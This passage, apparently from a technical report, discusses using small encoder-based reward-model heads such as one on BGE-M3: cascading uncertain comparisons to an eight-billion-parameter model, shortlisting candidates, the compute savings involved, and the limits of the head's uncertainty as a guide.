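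This is a warning for anyone who wants to train a chatbot against a head on BGE-M3, which isn't in the same model family as any chatbot. The study didn't include an encoder like this, so the effect is unknown. Choosing the best of several finished responses seems safer. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 responses.

### Sending difficult cases to a larger model

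A small model can score everything and pass only its uncertain cases to a larger one. For a Bradley-Terry head, the uncertain cases are the pairs with a predicted probability near 50%. If BGE-M3 scores the million responses and the eight-billion-parameter model rescores 30% of them, scoring takes a total of 13.8 hours instead of 39.5.

The saving is worthwhile only if the small model is uncertain about the comparisons it is likely to get wrong. *Diffusion Reward Models* offers some evidence, although its frozen encoder is large and the study did not pass uncertain cases to another model. Its head generates 32 scores for each response, and their spread indicates how reliable a comparison is. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, accuracy was 80.8% overall and 88.1% on the most certain 70%, so it was about 64% on the rest. A larger model that got 80% of the rest right would raise overall accuracy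 to 85.7%, but one that got 65% right would add almost nothing.

The head's uncertainty was a poor guide to its failures on instruction-following. In tests of choosing the best response, dropping the least certain 30% of cases raised accuracy from 50.8% to 57.0% on mathematics problems, but only from 62.9% to 64.3% on instruction-following. If the head can't detect a broken instruction, there is no reason for its uncertainty to rise when one occurs. It is safer to send prompts with calculations or explicit constraints to a program or a larger model, however confident the head is.

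When there are many candidates, a developer can use the head to shortlist them. Scoring 500 responses with BGE-M3 and rescoring the best 20 with the eight-billion-parameter model takes about 9% of the computation of scoring all 500 with the larger model. The larger model can't recover a good response that the head left off the list, so the developer should first score a sample of full candidate sets with both models and check how often the larger model's highest-scoring response is in the head's top 20.

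Another compromise is to fine-tune the encoder once and then freeze it. In *RAGCompass*, a model trained end to end and then frozen scored 0.360 with new heads, the same as with its original head. A developer could fine-tune BGE-M3 on a large preference dataset, embed the collection once with the tuned version, and train personal or specialised heads on the stored vectors. This would keep most of the savings from frozen vectors, although the encoder might lose information that later heads need.
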